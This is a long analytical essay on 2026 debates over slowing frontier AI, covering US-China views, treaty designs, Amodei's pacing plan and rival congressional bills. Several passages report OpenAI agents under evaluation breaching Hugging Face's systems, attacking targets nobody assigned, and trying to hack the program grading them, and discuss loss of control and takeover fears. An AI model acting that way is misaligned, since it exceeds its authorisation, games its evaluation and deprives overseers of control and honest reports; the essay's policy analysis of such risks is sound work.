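There is better evidence that Chinese and American views of the danger are converging. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

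The essay in the party journal doesn't commit the government to anything, but it presents the danger as a problem of global governance, which fits the remedies China already favours. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Neither proposal would pause AI development. Trump opposes a slowdown and has shown little interest in new international bodies, so the two governments could agree about the danger and still reject each other's remedies.

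Governments that agree on the facts might also keep racing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two countries can agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still choose differently. The leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Confidence that superintelligence is achievable makes racing more attractive in the model. If scientists convinced both governments that superintelligence was near, but not that it would be hard to control, their agreement could make a pause less likely.

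### The case for settling the facts first

Bommasani, who was also the first author of California's report on frontier AI, thinks scientists still lack a way to form a consensus on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research and identifies existing agreement, but it isn't designed to create more. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024, work on building consensus.

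Bommasani's best argument is that laws already depend on technical questions that researchers haven't settled. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models with "state of the art" methods, but researchers haven't agreed what those are. California's laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Some researchers defend this measure, some consider it a poor guide to risk, and others would combine it with other measures. Strict and lenient regulators would both benefit from an answer. As first steps, he suggests a standing working group, a track for papers that weigh conflicting evidence, and debates with surveys of attendees before and after the conference.

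He expects some researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy and that its peer review influences what the field considers credible. His proposal would cover questions that need scientific expertise, such as which tests to trust, and avoid broader ones, such as whether governments should regulate AI now.

Others will object that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before they built one through the IPCC. This is not very reassuring, because climate scientists could settle their arguments with measurements, while weeks of discussion in the 2023 experiment hardly changed the views of the worried experts and the sceptics.

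His other answers are better. People who disagree about priorities can still agree on better ways to measure what AI does, or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. For example, many experts accept that the risk of an open model should be judged by how much it adds to what people could already do, although they disagree about how much that is. People who agree in this way know what evidence to collect next.

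The restriction makes the proposal workable but also limits it, because researchers could agree on the best computing threshold and still disagree about whether companies above it should publish a document or stop training.

### When more science prolongs the dispute

Some scholars of science policy think the search for facts can make a political dispute worse. Sarewitz (2004) argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that a complicated problem supplies each side with respectable science. In disputes over genetically modified crops, molecular biologists, who study genes, may be reassured while ecologists, who study how plants spread, may be worried, and neither group need be mistaken. More research gives both sides more to cite and lets politicians postpone a decision while they wait for the results. Sarewitz thinks politicians should argue openly about values first,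 then use science to pursue the goal they choose.

*The Honest Broker* (Pielke, 2007) explains when to expect this problem. When a tornado may be heading for a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so information about its path largely settles what to do. In a dispute about abortion, people want different things, and more information won't make them agree.

The dispute about extinction from AI is closer to the tornado example, since even opponents like Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy want the same outcome. Sarewitz and Pielke's argument is therefore weaker here than in many environmental disputes. It becomes stronger once someone proposes a pause, which would burden some people more than others.

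Sarewitz's point about competing kinds of science also applies to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how slowly organisations adopt new technology, while the AI Futures Project emphasises how quickly AI is improving at research. Both can be right about the evidence they study, and collecting more of both kinds of evidence may not show which matters more.

Scientific reports may also arrive too late. The UN panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. If reports followed the IPCC's schedule, it would grow more than a thousandfold between them, even at the slower rate.

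The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covered evidence published before December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

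The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to. The February report defined loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control. The UN panel's definition covers any situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People stopped the OpenAI agents, so the incident doesn't meet the February definition. Still, a minister relying on the February report would have had little warning of what happened that summer.

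The UN panel published its brief on the incident in September instead of waiting for its next annual report, which is due to inform a meeting in May 2027. Such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so governments receive the findings sooner but have less reason to trust them.

### Treaties between governments that disagree about the risk

If governments can't wait until they agree about the danger, a treaty has to work both for those that think the risk is high and for those that think it is low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's laws, and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would monitor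 any cluster with more computing power than 16 leading AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, but their proposal doesn't require governments to share that view. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since societies take strict precautions against much smaller risks. They add that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and war, so governments that aren't worried about misaligned AI could still support it. Because neither the United States nor China was concerned enough to accept the full treaty in 2025, Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions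 as political support grows.

The 10% argument persuades only people who also think the treaty would work. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. This is why much of their proposal concerns chips, inspections and enforcement, which are meant to raise *e*. They accept that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. A government that fears those drawbacks more than they do could accept the 10% figure and still refuse to sign.

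The same disagreement would return when governments considered lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a strong record of alignment research and a consensus that its methods work. They add that leaders may want progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions could attract governments that care about those problems, but each would add a reason to keep the limits in place.

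In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) concentrates on how such an agreement should end. None of the earlier treaties he examined, including those on nuclear weapons, missile defence and the ozone layer, specified conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. He considers letting a council of experts decide when to relax the limits, but recognises that governments might refuse because the experts could be more or less cautious than they are, or could give different weights to unemployment and rogue AI.

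Finke therefore recommends limits that last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, which the signatories would have to approve jointly. He recommends joint approval because governments' beliefs differ, and it should prevent conditions that are too lax for the most worried governments or too strict for the least worried. If the signatories couldn't agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. A government could also leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement starting to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long.

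Finke assumes that signatories would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He bases this partly on the 2023 extinction statement, but the people who signed it later supported very different policies, and governments never signed it. If some governments were much less worried, the most important part of his proposal would be what happens when governments fail to agree.

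Suppose after five years one government shares Ann's 10% estimate of the danger and another shares Cara's 1%. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the limits stay until the signatories judge that the conditions for lifting them are met, which favours Ann's government. Under Finke's treaty, Cara's government can refuse an extension and the limits expire. This makes Finke's treaty less risky for Cara's government to sign, but Ann's government could count on only five years of protection.

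## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

A treaty to limit AI needs the support of governments whose companies are racing to build it. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American companies said publicly that the race should slow down, but President Trump didn't want to slow it. The company heads now agreed with many of their critics about the problem, but they hadn't agreed with those critics, or with one another, on how to slow the race.

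### From the summer's incidents to Amodei's plan

The most influential evidence came from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. In his September essay, Amodei describes them attacking targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the agents tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June.

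Company employees were already organising, and 1,134 of them published a joint statement on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders, Amodei among them. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't mention any incident, but argued that companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

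The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development rather than for a slowdown, so people with quite different estimates of the danger could sign. In comments on the statement, John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms", while Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on training models there and at OpenAI and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as telling the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die".

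Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

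Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them to learn how to control powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. In the rule for backing a remedy, better models raised both *p*, the probability of harm, and *e*, the share of the risk that a slowdown would remove.

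Musk said Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei. Sam Altman called the plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Trump told reporters the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. His adviser David Sacks said of the fears, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

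On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would make outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development compulsory.

### What people who fear AI want to do about it

The mildest remedy proposed is for companies to voluntarily give evaluators access. Amodei wants outsiders such as the testing organisation METR to have the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators could then check whether a company was keeping its promises and report incidents. Anthropic has started to admit such evaluators.

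The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump considered the accord "morally binding". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed. All of them could accept the same text because it didn't settle whether a law should follow.

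Two weeks earlier, a coalition of campaign groups had rejected voluntary measures in a letter to the Senate, writing that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" (published by ARI, 2026). They wanted binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as groups that work on extinction risk. In the 2025 campaign to save state AI laws, such groups had agreed on a measure without agreeing about the danger. In the 2026 letter, they jointly wrote that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and cited the summer's incidents as evidence.

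Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may be used to help build later ones. This wait would go further than audits. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He told a New York Times conference on 18 November that companies could keep selling access to existing models and make them more secure. He also said the pause would exempt narrow systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Sanders and Casar go further still with their permanent ban on superintelligence.

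| Remedy | Supporters | What it would slow | An objection from people who also fear AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluators | Amodei, Altman | Nothing directly | Companies decide how much to allow (coalition letter) |
| Compulsory testing, with a power to block models | Sponsors of three bills in Congress | Models that fail | It could start too late (Hashim and colleagues) |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Amodei | Use of much stronger models in AI research | It would delay full automation by only about two months (Lifland) |
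| Indefinite pause | Hendrycks | The largest training runs | Authoritarian states could take the lead (Amodei) |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | All advanced development at first | As for a pause (Amodei) |

Part of the disagreement is still about the danger. Amodei writes of the risks in his November essay that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Both can say that AI is extremely dangerous if built carelessly, but they disagree about how dangerous it would be if built carefully, and so about whether a few months of careful work would be enough.

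### Three bills and a leaked draft

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Lori Trahan wrote the revised FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican backing any of the three bills.

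Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The table shows how it differs from the other bills, based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues and on Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Evaluators who certify themselves |
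| Who can block a model | The new regulator | The new regulator | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What keeps a model off the market | The regulator finds it dangerous | The developer lacks approval | It fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | The department convinces the court of the risk |
| Stronger state laws on frontier AI | Survive | Survive | Survive | Federal law overrides them |

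These differences matter most when nobody can prove how dangerous a model is. Suppose tests suggest that a model might help people make a biological weapon, but experts disagree about how much. MONITOR would let the regulator block the model's release by withholding approval, while Anthropic's draft would let the company release it unless the government won its case. Legislators who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

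Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode found a further imbalance in Anthropic's draft. It would require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the company, its users and the public, but not the harm that releasing it could do. A judge would still hear the department's evidence of risk, but would not defer to the department or to the independent evaluators.

Anthropic had a reason to distrust officials. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A company that thinks AI is dangerous can also fear a government that uses safety powers to punish companies it dislikes. Hashim grants that the draft handled companies' security and automated research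 better than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, but argues that Anthropic put its business interests first.

The most surprising change is in preemption of state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a cosponsor, set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Amodei now says that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". About six weeks earlier, a draft from his company, Anthropic, would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic told critics that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough". The criticism probably explains the shift better than any new evidence about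 the danger.

Keeping the state laws may lose the revised FRONTIER Act some votes. Obernolte, a Republican, isn't formally supporting it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the White House to be unreceptive to a bill.

Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of development. It would let federal officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed the act in January 2027. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks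 AI might be able to improve itself without human help in 2027.

### Whether one company should slow down first

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why the companies needed permission to slow down. They don't need it, and Altman said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules. But a company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of slowing down and removes little of the risk if its rivals carry on. Amodei also thinks some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

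Anthropic's 14-day wait partly answers Sacks. It shows that a company can slow down a little by itself, but also how little one company is willing to do alone, since Anthropic wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long. Competition may be what keeps Anthropic from waiting longer, or the company may want credit for caution without giving up much.

Supporters of a worldwide pause also disagree about whether companies should stop on their own. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a strategy focused on getting companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He adds that the practical difference between them is smaller than it looks. They agree about the danger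 and largely about the goal, but disagree about whether other companies would follow one that stopped.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposes a compromise in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). A company would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume training if nobody followed, which would limit the harm from a failed pause. Alexander thinks it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts this, because the companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing. But his own plan has the same problem, since a company that had stopped would have to judge when its rivals had failed to follow.

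### How much of its lead the United States would lose

Trump's main objection is that China would catch up. Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so they disagree mainly about how much time the United States can spare. Amodei thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little advantage, especially if the government restricts chip exports.

Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty would halt the race to superintelligence, estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Two 90-day waits would use up that lead if they stopped all progress. Each wait would shorten the lead by less than 90 days, because companies could keep using their researchers and older models. But companies would have to wait again for each much stronger model, so the lost time would add up. Better evidence about the size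 of the American lead and how well export controls work would do more to settle this dispute than another incident involving rogue agents.

Amodei also ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He considers the most feasible to be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a shared limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

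Beijing dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as part of a "Cold War playbook". Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks it would let China catch up, while the Chinese government seems to suspect it is meant to keep China behind. Both could be right about different parts of Amodei's plan, since a slowdown helps the country that is behind and export controls hurt it.

### Surveillance and the risk of never restarting

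Hendrycks's proposal for a pause met a different objection at the New York conference. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). His objection is about what governments would do with the power to enforce a pause, so more evidence of danger wouldn't answer it.

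How much surveillance a pause needs depends on how small a dangerous training run can be. The largest runs use huge data centres, which inspectors can find without watching ordinary people's computers. Hendrycks would restrict only those runs, so at first his pause would require much less monitoring than the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which covers even clusters of little more than 16 leading chips. But his pause has no end date, and as researchers find ways to train powerful models with fewer chips, governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters or accept that the pause no longer worked. Hodak's objection therefore gets stronger the longer the pause lasts.

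Katja Grace, who helped lead the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks people around her worry too much about going too far. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She thinks badly designed rules would mostly slow AI by accident, which she considers a minor harm. She also thinks that involving the public isn't very dangerous, whereas some people she knows treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god".

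Her most important disagreement is about whether AI development would ever restart after a halt. She thinks it almost certainly would, because people wouldn't forget about a technology with such benefits. She compares those who fear a permanent halt to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out for fear of never getting warm again.

The pseudonymous writer wolajacy takes the opposite view in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026). The writer argues that AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that a pause would deter them. The writer accepts a moderate risk of extinction but considers it worse never to build superintelligence.

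In the earlier example, Ann expects the slowdown to prevent a loss of 40 and cause a loss of 20, for a net gain of 20. Suppose never building advanced AI would be as bad as the harm she fears, a loss of 1,000. A 2% chance that the slowdown becomes permanent would then add an expected loss of 20 and cancel the gain. Someone who shares Ann's view of the danger and accepts that comparison should oppose the slowdown if they put the chance at 5%, but support it if they share Grace's confidence that AI development would restart.

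Grace makes the stronger argument about whether AI development could restart after a pause. Investors may well leave, but wolajacy expects computers to keep improving in the long run without their money. That would make advanced AI cheaper to build each year, which suggests that a pause would delay it by years or decades rather than prevent it permanently. A long delay could still seriously harm people whom AI would have helped in that time.

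### Who would profit

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture" in late November, accusing Anthropic of wanting rules that would help it against its competitors. Karpf, who supports regulation, has a related suspicion. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every company slowed down equally, the leading company would keep its lead, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

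The original FRONTIER Act placed its heaviest duties on the largest developers, which makes the charge of regulatory capture less convincing. One of its sponsors said it covered only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. A new company could start without meeting most of the Act's requirements.

Critics of Anthropic's leaked draft made nearly the opposite accusation, that the company wanted rules too weak to restrain anyone, along with protection from stronger state laws. That is also a way to profit from regulation, and the evidence for it is better because the text of the draft supports it. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the day of the November essay, but this is weaker evidence because investors may just have expected the plan to do the company little harm.

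Distrust of the companies also makes their leaders poor advocates. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI executives, who were becoming "a monumental political liability". A senator who fully believes Amodei's warning may still not want to be seen passing his bill. Coxon gave up his job to issue a similar warning, so he is harder to accuse of seeking profit from it.

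### Whether stronger evidence narrowed the choice

The evidence of danger grew a great deal during 2026, and most people who took it seriously came to want stronger measures. In January, Amodei thought "the right place to start" was a law requiring transparency (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By November he wanted a legal speed limit on AI development. But others had also come to favor stronger measures, so his position wasn't much closer to theirs. Lifland now wants a pause as soon as possible, and Hendrycks, who kept any specific measure out of the one-sentence warning of 2023, now proposes an indefinite pause.

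Hendrycks thought "a more blunt intervention" was needed because companies had spent years defeating the narrower rules he once preferred. He also thought the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, which let politicians discuss a pause openly. The incidents had little to do with his reasoning. If other people who wanted milder rules react to defeat as he did, companies that fight transparency and testing laws may face harsher demands later.

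There are two signs that the dispute is narrowing. All three bills in Congress include outside testing and a power to block dangerous models, which California dropped when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. Many of the proposals now single out automated AI research. Amodei wants to slow it, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials restrict it. Casar, who still wants to ban superintelligence, said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

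Agreement on that target may be easier because researchers at the companies can already see AI speeding up their work. But the target doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough. A company might accept a rule that keeps one person in charge of a thousand AI systems doing research, but Casar might strongly object to it.

White House officials still reject a slowdown, but they have accepted some of the same measures as people who fear extinction. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also note that MONITOR's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

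### Whether the remedies changed anyone's view of the danger

Sacks is the most obvious candidate for solution aversion because he opposes regulation and calls the fears a panic, but he may have doubted the danger all along. He backed the attempt to stop states from regulating AI in 2025, before the companies called for a slowdown. Showing that the remedy changed his mind would require an earlier statement in which he took the danger more seriously, and even then he might have changed it for another reason. Trump's complaint that "very negative forces" were behind opposition to AI is about the motives of the people giving the warnings, so it fits distrust of the messenger at least as well as solution aversion.

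Mowshowitz makes a similar accusation against Amodei, in the other direction. Amodei holds that careful work can make the risks acceptable, and Mowshowitz writes that he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to make it safer. Someone who runs an AI company has a strong motive to believe this. But Amodei says he came to see the risks as controllable before he helped found Anthropic, in which case the belief led to the company. His account can't settle whether the belief or the company came first in his thinking, because the motive would affect his memory too.

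In September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered the American calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering". In November an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival, and presented this as a problem for global governance, which Beijing favours. The danger may have been easier to acknowledge when it wasn't tied to a plan to preserve the American lead. But the spokesman may have been objecting to fear of China rather than fear of AI, and someone else wrote the journal's essay.
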